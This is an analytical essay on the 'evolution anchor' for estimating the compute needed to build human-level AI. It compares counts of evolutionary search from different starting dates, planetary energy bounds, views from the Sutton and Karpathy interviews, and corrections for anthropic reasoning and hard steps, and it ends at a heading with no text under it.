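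An engineer can also provide rivals without simulating a second species. Programs that learn to play games often train against copies of themselves, so the opposition improves at the same pace as the learner. Every copy is already part of the population being trained. Something similar may have happened among hominins, who competed with one another and are all in the lineage-only count.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a neighbouring species had to evolve and whether its brain mattered. A simple rule for how much fruit a tree bears could perhaps replace a pollinating insect. A predator that learns its prey's habits is harder to replace, because a fixed rule would stop posing a new problem once the prey had found a way round it.

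### A count between the two extremes

Winfield's formula for artificial evolution helps to show what adding such neighbours would cost:

*E* = *g* × *p* × *e*

Here *E* is the energy needed to evolve a creature, *g* is the number of generations, *p* is the population, and *e* is the energy needed to simulate and test one individual. Each additional species adds its own product of *g*, *p* and *e*, so a hundred rival species with populations and brains like those of hominins would multiply the hominin total by about a hundred, from 7 × 10^31 to 7 × 10^33 FLOP. This hundredfold change is as large as the effect of moving the date in an all-animals count, but the resulting total is still 300,000 times smaller than the total for all animals since the split.

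A broader count might include all the wild mammals of Africa, where hominins lived for most of their history. If Africa, with about a fifth of the world's land, also had a fifth of the 5 × 10^19 to 5 × 10^20 neurons in wild mammals, the total over 6 million years would be between 2 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^38 FLOP. This is at least 300,000 times the figure for Winfield's 1,000 hominins and only 10 to 100 times less than the figure for all animals. The estimate is rough because it includes many mammals that never met a hominin and leaves out birds, reptiles and insects, but it suggests that a defensible count of our ancestors' neighbours could fall almost anywhere between those two figures.

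Ahuja and Schmidt had the same difficulty when they tried to work out the smallest environment in which intelligence might evolve again. A simulation could cover a limited region, but conditions there would depend on the world outside, and a smaller space would hold fewer organisms and produce fewer mutations. Simulating only the detail that human senses can perceive would leave out microorganisms that strongly influenced our evolution. A simulation could also skip long periods in which little changed, but only if someone knew which periods those were.

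Simulating the physical surroundings need not take much compute. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that a world as detailed as a current model of the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP to run for a billion years. If all the animals could share one such world, that would be a five-hundredth of the lineage-only total from the first neurons. Adding other brains to that world takes far more compute.

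Winfield expects artificial evolution to need whole communities of species that evolve together, which he calls scaffolds. He starts with a robot controller of about 100 artificial neurons. Evolving one might take 100 simulated robots and 1,000 generations. This would take ten hours on a workstation of the time and use about 9,000 kilojoules, or 90 joules per robot tested. He estimates from synapse counts that testing a creature with a human-sized brain would take 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy as testing one with a nematode's.

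For the 400 million individuals in Winfield's hominid stage, these figures give 360 to 36,000 EJ, or 20 to 2,000 times what the real hominids used. More efficient computers would lower the total, but longer tests, which Winfield thinks complex creatures would need, would raise it. His total for a single species, without any rivals or prey, is of the same order as the world's yearly energy use or well above it.

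### Energy totals for the whole planet

Another way to avoid deciding which species mattered is to count all the energy that reaches the Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a calculation by Ege Erdil that treats the planet as a computer running on sunlight. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which rises with temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of outer space, the energy the Earth absorbs in a year would be enough to erase about 10^47 bits.

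Erdil then makes several deductions:

- two to three orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures;
- four to five because real physical systems are much less efficient than the limit;
- two to three because most of the energy does not go into evolution;
- two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3.

*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* gives 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years, as a bound large enough to be safe. The billion-year figure is 10,000 times Cotra's total. The deductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, so the result could have been from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

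Ahuja and Schmidt replace Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human. Most sunlight never powers information processing, so they assume the average joule reaching the Earth produced less computation than a joule of human food. Their upper bound is 2 × 10^40 FLOP if they divide the brain's computation by the whole body's energy use, and 6 × 10^40 if they divide it by the brain's alone. Both are slightly below Cotra's 10^41. Their best guesses are much lower, at about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

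The spreadsheet *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution* defines the total as the energy in the system divided by the energy cost of one FLOP. This conversion alone doesn't produce the published upper bounds. A human body uses about 100 watts while its brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of absorbed sunlight would come to 4 × 10^46 FLOP, about two million times the published figure. The published bound must therefore include large further deductions or an error.

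Ahuja and Schmidt's proposed bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP can be checked against Winfield's estimate of photosynthesis, which covers only energy that living things captured. That energy comes to about 2 × 10^12 EJ over the last billion years. At the human body's efficiency, it would yield 2 × 10^43 FLOP, a thousand times the proposed bound. The bound is therefore better treated as one possible estimate than as a ceiling.

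These planetary totals don't depend on which animals count as part of the search, so of the two choices only the date affects them. Starting Erdil's calculation 6 million years ago instead of a billion lowers the total from 10^45 to 6 × 10^42 FLOP, which is still 60 times Cotra's total for the whole history of nervous systems.

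## What a later starting date takes for granted

The hominin total is an upper bound only if the engineer already has the equivalent of an ape's brain, and if further search can improve that equivalent as well as it could improve a real ape's brain.

A safe with two doors illustrates the logic. The outer door has a six-digit code and the inner door has a three-digit code, so a burglar who tries every combination needs at most 1,000,000 attempts for the outer door and 1,000 for the inner one. The limit of 1,000 holds for a burglar who starts at the inner door or reaches it by tunneling past the outer one. It is about a thousand times too low for a burglar who must open both doors, and a burglar who tunnels straight into the vault needs neither figure.

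For the search that led to humans, the sum is:

cost of the whole search = cost of reaching an ape + cost of getting from an ape to a human

The hominin total, at most about 6 × 10^35 FLOP, covers only the search from ape to human. Quoting it as the whole amount assumes that reaching the ape takes no compute. That would be nearly correct if engineers could build the equivalent of an ape with anything like present methods, because even a training run a billion times larger than GPT-3's would take 10^32 FLOP and add less than a thousandth to the hominin total. The dispute is therefore about whether engineers have a substitute for the ape.

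Every other starting date also takes for granted the steps that came before it. Even Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP starts from a working neuron. The total also leaves out any luck that those earlier steps required.

### Which abilities engineers can bypass

One way to choose the starting date is to use Shulman and Bostrom's criterion that only the problems engineers "cannot trivially bypass" should count. Engineers can bypass a problem if intelligence doesn't depend on solving it, or if they have an easy-to-make substitute for evolution's solution that later stages can build on.

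Metabolism is the clearest case of something evolution had to produce but an engineer does not, since computers run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom think the evolution of life's molecules may have accounted for a large part of all the selection that has taken place on Earth. Leaving it out of the count can therefore make the estimated search much smaller without omitting anything an engineer needs.

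We can probably take neurons for granted too. Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons well, and most machine learning uses much simpler artificial neurons. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the models may have small flaws that matter, in which case the evolution of early neurons solved a design problem that nobody has noticed. But even a perfect model of a neuron wouldn't show how to connect billions of them, and a count from the first neurons is meant to measure the difficulty of that problem.

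Vision and movement are harder to classify. The artificial environments that Shulman and Bostrom prefer would reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reactions or sharp vision. This in effect assumes that intelligence can do without much of what animals evolved for sensing and acting. If it can't, engineers need substitutes. Image-recognition programs can replace part of vision, but skilled movement has been harder to reproduce. Cotra noted in 2020 that factory tasks such as tying knots and folding had been difficult for ordinary robotics because of tiny variations from one case to the next. Robots could learn such skills in the real world, which would remove the need to simulate it. But robots of ordinary size also act at ordinary speed, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that repeating important stages of evolution with them might take millions of years.

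Engineers have a substitute for only part of social learning. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the computer scientist, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brings up an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and nobody could work them all out alone. Young hunters copy their elders and make small changes, so knowledge builds up over generations. Engineers can already do the copying, because they can duplicate a trained program exactly, but they have made less progress on building up knowledge. In *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), another interview by Patel, the AI researcher says that language models don't yet have a culture of their own. For example, they don't write books for one another or keep a growing record for their own use.

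Language models learned to write fluently from text that people wrote. So although language looks like the easiest ability to bypass, the substitute comes from the species whose evolution the count is supposed to measure.

A count from the hominin split assumes that engineers can bypass everything on this list except language and the human form of social learning.

### Time spent as a sign of difficulty

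The late steps in evolution could still have been easy, even if engineers have nothing equivalent to an ape to start from. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that they were. Most of evolutionary history had passed before animals could sense their surroundings and move about in them skilfully. Language, reasoning and expert knowledge followed in a comparatively short time. Brooks concluded that these later abilities must be fairly simple once an animal can perceive and act, and that AI researchers should start with simple robots in the real world.

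His conclusion is also conditional. It implies that evolution needed little search to get from an ape to a human but a lot to get to the ape, which is a reason not to mistake the hominin total for the total of the whole search.

The dates fit his argument, since the hominins make up only 1% of the 600 million years since the first neurons. But years are only one measure of how much search took place. If our earlier ancestors bred once a year on average, the hominins account for about 0.04% of the generations. With Winfield's population sizes, they account for about 30% of the neuron-seconds along the human line, so by that measure the late steps took a substantial share of the search.

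A long delay can also have causes other than difficulty, such as slow breeding. A genetic change that needs 1,000 generations to spread takes 25,000 years in animals that reproduce at age 25, but only 1,000 years in animals that reproduce at age one. Some abilities may also show their benefits only over a long life. Cotra's main example is learning complicated new skills efficiently over months or years, which natural selection could act on only if generations lasted several years. But correcting for generation length does not weaken Brooks's argument. Our early ancestors were small and probably bred quickly, so the correction makes the hominin stage look even shorter.

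Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes a different cause of delay. Each animal starts learning from scratch and goes through billions of small learning steps before it dies, and evolution then takes a single step. Almost everything the animal learned is lost unless its species has culture. Patel cites Pope's example of farming, which began only about 10,000 years ago, although people seem to have had modern minds by 60,000 years ago. On this account, people spent the 50,000 years in between accumulating knowledge, so the length of that period is not evidence of how hard it was to evolve the brain.

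The environment can also delay evolution. Animals that breathe oxygen could not evolve until there was enough of it in the air, and Shulman and Bostrom note that earlier organisms took hundreds of millions of years to produce it. Patel suggests that this was the main obstacle to animal intelligence. In his account, squirrel-level intelligence appeared almost as soon as oxygen levels rose, right after the Cambrian explosion, when many animal groups appeared quickly. If so, the underlying algorithm may be quite simple. This would undercut Brooks's argument, because the long wait would be due to chemistry rather than the difficulty of perception and movement.

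The fossil record doesn't support a squirrel in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. The first mammals lived roughly 300 million years later, and in Bennett's account the ability to plan arrived only with them. The point about oxygen still holds for the time before animals, when luck with brain design couldn't have helped.

Selection for intelligence may have been absent for most of evolutionary history. A bird with a much larger brain would be too heavy to fly, however well its brain was designed. Patel credits Shulman and the writer Gwern with the view that the human line had an unusual way of life. Hands made it worthwhile to learn to use tools, and processing food outside the body left more energy for the brain, so each small gain in intelligence brought a benefit. Gwern adds that selection favours learning only for a narrow range of problems. If a problem matters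 too little, learning to solve it isn't worthwhile. If it matters a great deal and stays the same, selection can build the solution into the genes. Karpathy accordingly expects intelligence to evolve where conditions change quickly and unpredictably.

Brooks himself gives a further reason for caution in *Intelligence without reason*, an essay from the same year. He observes that evolution patched animals together from earlier designs to meet the latest pressures, so nervous systems probably contain leftovers, as our skeletons and digestive systems do. Copying these leftovers might distract an engineer. If so, some of the time that his other essay treats as a sign of difficulty went into features an engineer doesn't need to reproduce.

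Karpathy tried the same kind of inference and found it unreliable. Bacteria existed for about two billion years before complex cells appeared, he told Patel, so that step was probably hard. Animals have existed for perhaps a tenth of the Earth's history, which suggests that intelligence was "not too tricky". Yet he finds it surprising that intelligence evolved at all, and would have expected animals to keep evolving bigger muscles instead. How long a step took is at best weak evidence of how hard it was, and the evidence is weaker still when the step was quick, because that may have been luck.

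### What current AI systems add

Since Brooks wrote, engineers have built systems that reason and use language without anything like an animal stage. Patel points out that by 2025 language models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

Physical skills have come more slowly. Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, and in October 2025 he told Patel that self-driving was "nowhere near done". A truck had driven itself in a demonstration in 1986, and he had taken a faultless ride in a driverless car in about 2014. But few cars were in service, and people in remote control centres still helped them. Driving is only one physical task, though, and part of its delay comes from the safety standard it has to meet. Karpathy estimates that getting from 90% to 99% reliability takes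 as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%, and roads demand several more such steps, so a usable product can come decades after a demonstration.

AI systems lack more than physical skill. Patel observed that all mammals keep learning throughout their lives and AI systems don't, whereas AI systems can solve mathematical problems that almost no animal can. Sutton replied that this was Moravec's paradox (named after the same Hans Moravec), the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and vice versa.

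Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning for computers, holds a view close to Brooks's. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "a small veneer". Squirrels learn by predicting what will happen and trying things out, and nobody gives them examples of correct behaviour to copy. Sutton agrees with Henrich about how culture works but thinks culture adds only a little to these basic processes. He doesn't count success at mathematics as evidence against his view, because working out the consequences of assumptions is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world responds. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

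The achievements of language models may show that the late steps took little computation and didn't depend on the earlier ones. Training GPT-3 took several trillion times less computation than the hominin total allows. An animal's rewards might also be unnecessary. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a system trained only to reduce its prediction errors still has to compress its data, and in doing so learns useful abstractions and a model of the world.

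Attempts to build programs that act also suggest that the animal stage is unnecessary. At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on a program that learned to use web pages by pressing keys and moving a mouse. It earned rewards by chance so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. He told Patel that researchers now train such programs on top of a language model, with much better results. These programs learn language before skilled action, whereas evolution produced skilled action first.

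The other reading is that the systems inherit the results of the whole search through human text. People wrote that text with brains that had half a billion years of animal evolution behind them, and the work of training a model includes none of that evolution. The speed of training is therefore no evidence of how many attempts the search would take without human text.

*Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025), a reply to Sutton, supports this reading. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, far too soon to have learned how by random attempts, so evolution must have prepared its brain. Engineers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they can train a network on an enormous number of internet documents, which gives it a starting point that it can improve later by trial and error. Karpathy calls this first stage "our crappy evolution", and calls the resulting networks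 ghosts rather than animals because they are imperfect copies of what people have written.

Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of learning, not the knowledge itself. The human genome is too small to specify the brain's connections. Cotra puts its content at 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10^9 bits, and a brain has at least 10^14 synapses, so even one bit per synapse would require more than 10,000 times as much information. Karpathy conceded part of the point. He thinks a network trained on text learns facts and, separately, develops general procedures, such as the ability to pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its input. Only the procedures resemble the product of evolution, and he suspects the facts may even get in the way.

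The slow progress of robots fits both readings. If the late steps were easy, as Brooks thought, then physical skill should be the harder part. If language models owe their abilities to human text, physical skill should also lag, because people write down little of what they know about balance and grip. Even if a language model proved something nobody had proved before, that would not settle the matter. It would show that the model can go beyond the text it learned from, but the model might still have needed that text to start.

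A better test is a system that learns without human examples. Karpathy discusses the best-known case, AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. It beat AlphaGo, an earlier program that had started from human games, so the inheritance was unnecessary for Go. But Karpathy points out that Go is a simple, closed world, and he knows of no single method that could learn about the real world in the same way. Until someone finds one, the inheritance reading is better supported for language and general reasoning.

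The choice between the readings matters less for an engineer's budget. The text already exists and takes few resources to use, so under the bypass criterion it counts as a substitute however much evolution it took to produce. Sutton expects human text to run out and systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those that depend on it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel later compared human text to fossil fuels, which are also finite but did not lead civilisation to a dead end.

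The hominin total fits this situation badly because it estimates how much search it takes to add language and science when starting with an ape's brain and no human text. Engineers today have the text, but they lack much of what an ape or a squirrel can do. If Sutton is right that those abilities are most of intelligence, then most of the problems that engineers can't bypass were solved before the hominin split, and the relevant bounds are the totals that start with the vertebrates or the first neurons. Karpathy thinks it possible that engineers will start from text and gradually make their systems more like animals. No stage of evolution corresponds to that route, so no starting date shows how much search it would take.

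## One success on one planet and the expected cost of the search

Every total so far is the cost of one history that ended with humans. Someone who repeated the search might fail several times first and would have to pay for the failures too. If every attempt costs the same, the average bill is:

expected cost = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

If the search starts at the hominin split, the corrected ceiling is 6 × 10^35 FLOP, which rounds up to 10^36. If only one planet in a thousand gets from apes to human intelligence in the time Earth took, the search needs a thousand attempts on average, or 10^39 FLOP. There would still be a 37% chance that a thousand attempts all failed. A 95% chance of at least one success would take about 3,000 attempts.

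| Chance of getting from ape to human in one attempt | Expected cost in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Certain | 10^36 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^39 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^41 |
| 1 in 10^20 | 10^56 |

If the hominin stage had a one in 100,000 chance of producing intelligence, the expected computation needed to repeat it until it succeeded would equal Cotra's total for all nervous activity since the first neurons. With odds that low, an engineer might therefore save no computation by starting the search at the hominin stage.

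For simplicity, the formula assumes that each failed attempt takes as much computation as the successful history, although a population that died out early would take less. It also limits each attempt to 6 million years. Apes that had not produced anything like humans by then might still do so later, so the chance of success depends on how long the engineer is willing to wait.

### Luck before and after the starting date

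The size of the correction depends on which stage was unlikely to succeed. Suppose evolution gets from the first neurons to apes on one planet in a thousand, and apes then always lead to humans. An engineer who already has the equivalent of an ape still needs 10^36 FLOP, because the unlikely stage is complete. The expected total for an engineer who starts with neurons is 10^44 FLOP, a thousand times Cotra's total.

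If the luck came after the apes instead, the computation needed for a search that starts with hominins increases a thousandfold. The computation needed when starting with neurons then depends on whether the engineer can save a copy of the simulated apes. If so, each failure means repeating only the last stage rather than starting again from the first neurons.

| Stage with a 1 in 1,000 chance | Start with an ape's equivalent | Start with neurons, apes saved | Start with neurons, apes not saved |
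|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^36 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP |
| Neurons to apes | 10^36 FLOP | 10^44 FLOP | 10^44 FLOP |
| Apes to humans | 10^39 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP | 10^44 FLOP |

One comment in a discussion of *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* applies the same reasoning to the origin of life. All the luck may have gone into that step, and AI researchers already have its equivalent. But if the luck went into the step from apes to humans, building human-level AI might take far more computation than anyone will have.

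Starting the count at apes is justified only if the engineer's starting system shares whatever made apes easy to improve on. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* suggests that the lucky step may have been an early nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. If so, an engineer's substitute might match an ape's behaviour without having that hidden advantage. The engineer would then still have to find it, even though evolution found it before the starting date.

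### What one success reveals about the odds

We cannot reliably estimate the chance of evolving intelligence from its success on Earth. Shulman explains why by comparing intelligence with sonar, which also evolved here. An engineer can sensibly infer that sonar is about as hard to produce as one would expect for 4 billion years of evolution, because if it were very hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it. The same inference fails for intelligence, because every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens.

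The economist Robin Hanson (1998) describes this as a sampling problem. Because of the observation selection effect, Earth is not a random sample, so the time a step took here may not be a fair guide to how long it usually takes.

The effect applies to the whole chain of events that led to us. *Observer selection effects* imagines a species that owes its existence to a stabilising moon, a giant planet that deflects comets, a freak chemical event that produced cells, and a long series of improbable evolutionary steps. Every intelligent species in the universe would have similar coincidences in its past. *The Future of Human Evolution* adds that life's long record of success on Earth is no evidence that its prospects were good. Even a theory on which intelligence is very rare predicts the record we see, since we would not find ourselves on a planet where life died out early.

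The odds of intelligence evolving could be extremely low without our noticing. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) estimates that the observable universe probably contains no more than 10^24 planets. One or more steps in our evolution could have had a chance far below one in 10^24 of happening on any given planet, in which case they would have happened nowhere else in the observable universe.

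Shulman and Bostrom call intelligence "non-hard" if a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. At the opposite extreme, which they call "hard" intelligence, workable designs are rare and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces it. Engineers relying on evolution would then have to simulate so many planets that the total for Earth's history would be useless as a bound on the search.

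### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Whether our existence favours one of these hypotheses depends on a disputed question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom compare two answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a reference class, such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist.

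A thought experiment called God's Coin Toss illustrates the difference. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and then you learn that your room is one of the first ten.

With SSA, you start at even odds, because everyone would be in your position whichever way the coin fell. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. Everyone has one of those rooms if the coin fell heads, but only one person in a hundred does if it fell tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails and has a probability of 100/101.

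With SIA, you start by favouring tails 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people who might be you. The news about your room favours heads by the same factor, so you end at even odds.

| Rule | Chance of heads before you learn your room | Chance of heads after |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The SSA answer depends on the reference class. If the class includes only people who have learned that they are in one of the first ten rooms, learning this leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. SIA avoids this dependence. A wider class contains more observers, which makes the hypothesis more likely, but your own observations become a smaller part of the class, and the two effects cancel.

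Shulman offers a simpler case in support of SIA. A radio station tosses a coin, then calls one random telephone number if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, the coin is far more likely to have landed tails. The analogy is imperfect because you had a phone before the station called, whereas observers are not picked from a group of people who already exist.

He also mentions collective betting as a motive for SIA. Suppose everyone in God's Coin Toss, before learning their room number, bets a dollar at even odds on tails. Together they win $1,000 if the coin fell tails and lose $10 if it fell heads. People who want the group to do well should therefore bet as if tails were 100 times as likely as heads, which matches the odds under SIA. A critic can answer that this shows how to bet on behalf of a group, not what to believe.

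### Why SIA favours easy evolution

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates of human survival and travel speed* (2021) states SIA as a formula for revising probabilities:

revised probability ∝ original probability × number of observers

Shulman and Bostrom apply the rule to the evolution of intelligence. Under the non-hard intelligence hypothesis, 10^1000 times as many planets produce observers like us as under the hard intelligence hypothesis. Someone who starts out equally confident in the two should end up thinking the non-hard hypothesis is 10^1000 times as likely.

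Almost no evidence could outweigh odds that large. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that biological evidence favoured hard intelligence by a trillion trillion (10^24) to one. The odds would still favour non-hard intelligence by 10^976 to one, and a believer in SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent on it.

However, SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, so it does not favour the easiest possible evolution. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth. If it arose quickly and reliably, more planets would have it, but fewer would have acquired it this late. We also see no aliens, and if the galaxy were crowded with older civilisations, they might have colonised the Earth before humans could evolve.

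Under SIA, the most likely explanation for the empty sky is that something stops civilisations after they arise. Perhaps they cannot cross interstellar space, or they nearly always destroy themselves first. Under SIA, these explanations become more probable because they allow many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that even someone who initially gave them only a 0.1% chance would come to prefer them to the explanation that intelligence is rare.

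This result is weaker if advanced civilisations run computer simulations of people with experiences like ours, because simulated people could vastly outnumber those who evolved. The number of observers would then depend mostly on how much of the universe's computing material civilisations use. Once civilisations are common enough to use most of it, making evolution still easier adds few observers. Under SIA, intelligence could then be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. Odds of one in 10^1000 would still be ruled out, but the hominin total could still need a thousandfold correction.

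Some philosophers and scientists object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from the mere fact that we exist. Shulman calls the reasoning "almost an a priori argument", because it overwhelms most starting opinions almost regardless of the data. Many people also find it hard to accept that, under SIA, anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. A reader of a post announcing the paper by Shulman and Bostrom replied that this only shows the danger of using infinity carelessly. But an infinite universe is an ordinary hypothesis in cosmology, and a rule meant to settle empirical questions should be able to handle it.

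In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković examines several arguments for SIA and finds each flawed or at best inconclusive. He describes SIA as an attempt to escape the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place among all humans that humanity will probably not last long. Ege Erdil, who raised the problem of luck for Cotra's estimate, also thinks SIA is unjustifiable. His worry about the estimate depends on that view, since someone who accepts SIA can immediately dismiss the most extreme corrections.

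### What the self-sampling assumption leaves open

SSA gives no such reassurance. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all its members come from planets where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. Our existence then fits both hypotheses equally well, so it doesn't change their odds. Someone who thought beforehand that apes lead to humans on one planet in a million should still think so.

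Features that intelligence doesn't require can still provide evidence about how often they evolve. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose it is equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us also have animals that echolocate. Finding bats on our planet makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. Under SSA, our existence doesn't show how much luck it took to produce life, complex cells, nervous systems and humans, so an investigator has to look at the timing of past steps, abilities that evolved outside our own line, and direct biological evidence. Shulman thinks this kind of evidence shifts the odds, but not by extreme factors, so the answer still depends heavily on the probabilities one starts with.

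This makes the average number of attempts a poor summary for anyone who takes SSA seriously. Suppose a forecaster is 99% confident that apes nearly always lead to humans, but gives a 1% chance to odds of one in a million. The average is then about 10,000 attempts, almost all of it due to the 1% chance, although the forecaster is 99% sure that one or two would be enough. If the 1% went to hard intelligence instead, the average would be 10^998 attempts.

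It is more useful to state the probability that a given amount of computation would be enough. Cotra's forecast does this, and it gives a 10% chance that the requirement is higher than all six of its hypotheses predict. That 10% allows for the possibility that evolution on Earth succeeded through luck we can't see. It can cover this possibility however unlikely intelligence was to evolve, because requirements of 10^60 and 10^1000 FLOP are equally out of reach.

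### Attempts to put a size on the correction

In *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil begins with the simple correction, which divides the computation evolution used on Earth by the probability that this much is enough to produce intelligence. In an infinite universe, arbitrarily many planets could have failed, so the correction seems to have no limit.

One reader objected that Erdil's estimate added too much computation for failed searches. Running a search on many planets and keeping the best result is much less useful than running one search for the same total time, because each new planet starts from nothing, while a longer search keeps the steps it has already completed. Evolution on Earth was limited by the planet's habitable lifetime, but a simulation could run for longer.

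Erdil then estimated how much longer the search would need. His model assumes that intelligence requires *N* hard steps in a fixed order, each with a constant and small chance of happening in any given year. The chance of completing any one of them grows in proportion to the time available, so for short times:

chance of completing all *N* steps ∝ *T*^*N*

Here *T* is the time available. With ten hard steps, doubling the time makes success about a thousand times as likely.

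The model also requires an estimate of the chance of success on one planet, which Erdil takes from Hanson's later work on "grabby" civilisations, which expand visibly through space. If such civilisations start about a billion light years apart, each arises in a volume containing roughly 10^20 planets. The chance per planet is then about 10^-20 in 10 billion years. Raising this to roughly even odds requires increasing *T* by a factor of about 10^(20/*N*). With ten steps, *T* increases by a factor of 100, to 1,000 billion years.

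| Hard steps | Factor by which the search must lengthen | Cotra's 10^41 FLOP multiplied by that factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |
| 12 | 50 | 5 × 10^42 |

The correction gets smaller as the number of hard steps grows, because the same tiny overall chance is spread over more steps, so each is less improbable. Erdil leaves out smaller terms, and an exact calculation for ten equally hard steps gives a factor of about 200 instead of 100.

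The assumption that the steps are equally hard matters much more. If there are two steps, each with a chance of 10^-10 in 10 billion years, a search 10^10 times as long would have a fair chance of completing both. If one step instead had a chance of 1 in 100 and the other 10^-18, the overall chance would be the same, but the search would have to be about 10^18 times as long. The hardest step determines how long the search must be, so Erdil's rule gives the smallest correction that fits a given chance of success.

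The 10^-20 may instead be too low as an estimate of how often intelligence evolves. It is the chance that a planet produces a civilisation that spreads visibly, and many intelligent species might never leave their home planet. If so, the correction would be smaller.

Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* puts Erdil's correction at up to six orders of magnitude, which raises the evolution anchor from 10^41 to as much as 10^47 FLOP. It doesn't show the calculation. It attributes to Hanson a range of 3 to 12 hard steps and a best estimate of six, though Erdil's own comment puts Hanson's estimate at around ten. The rule gives 6.7 orders of magnitude for three steps and only 3.3 for six. Six orders of magnitude is therefore near the top of what this model yields, though unequal steps could push the true correction well beyond it.

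Ahuja and Schmidt also report a case that needs no correction. If all the abilities that matter for general intelligence arose in the last 10 million years, and hard steps are spaced roughly evenly through Earth's history, then the last hard step came long before those abilities did, so the luck was over before the hominin search began. Ahuja and Schmidt caution that these numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model. The case for no correction also requires the engineer to have an adequate substitute for everything older than 10 million years.

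The starting date affects the upper figure too. Erdil's 10^-20 covers everything from a lifeless planet to a spacefaring civilisation, while Cotra's total begins with the first neurons. Multiplying her total by a million assumes that some of the hard steps came after neurons. If the only hard steps were the origin of life and of complex cells, her total needs no correction for luck. The Space Review's *Evolving intelligent life took billions of years* questions whether the evolution of humanlike intelligence was so improbable. If there were no hard steps, no correction would be needed for any starting date.

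Another comment on Erdil's question proposed a much milder adjustment. Evolution might have been unlucky as well as lucky, so the central estimate could stay the same but become less certain, with perhaps a 10% chance that it should be ten times higher and a 10% chance that it should be ten times lower. A reply pointed to the absence of visible aliens. If the reason for their absence lies in our past, at least one step must have needed exceptional luck, and bad luck elsewhere is unlikely to cancel it. The reply leaves open which step that was, and an engineer who already has its equivalent does not have to search for it.

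## What the timing of past steps shows

If intelligence depends on improbable steps, the dates of those steps should follow a recognisable pattern on planets where it evolved. The physicist Brandon Carter worked out this pattern in 1983 and concluded that at least one step in our past was very unlikely. He treated Earth as a random planet among those with intelligent life, as one would under the self-sampling assumption.

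*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three lengths of time that Carter compared. The first is the time from the Earth's formation to the appearance of humans, about 5 billion years in Carter's round figures. The second is the time he expected the planet to stay habitable, about 10 billion years, which is the main lifetime of the Sun. The third is the average time intelligence would take to evolve on a planet that stayed habitable forever, which is unknown.

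Biology determines the average time intelligence takes to evolve, and nuclear physics determines the Sun's lifetime, so Carter saw no reason for the two to be similar. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligence, but the few that did would often do so late, as ours did. Carter therefore thought the longer average more likely.

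A long series of easy steps could also explain the late date. A thousand steps averaging 4.5 million years would take about 4.5 billion years, give or take 140 million. But the total could just as easily have been 45 million years or 450 billion, so a total within a factor of about two of the Sun's lifetime would be a coincidence. Carter thought such a coincidence implausible unless separate evidence supported it.

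### Why the dates don't reveal how hard a step was

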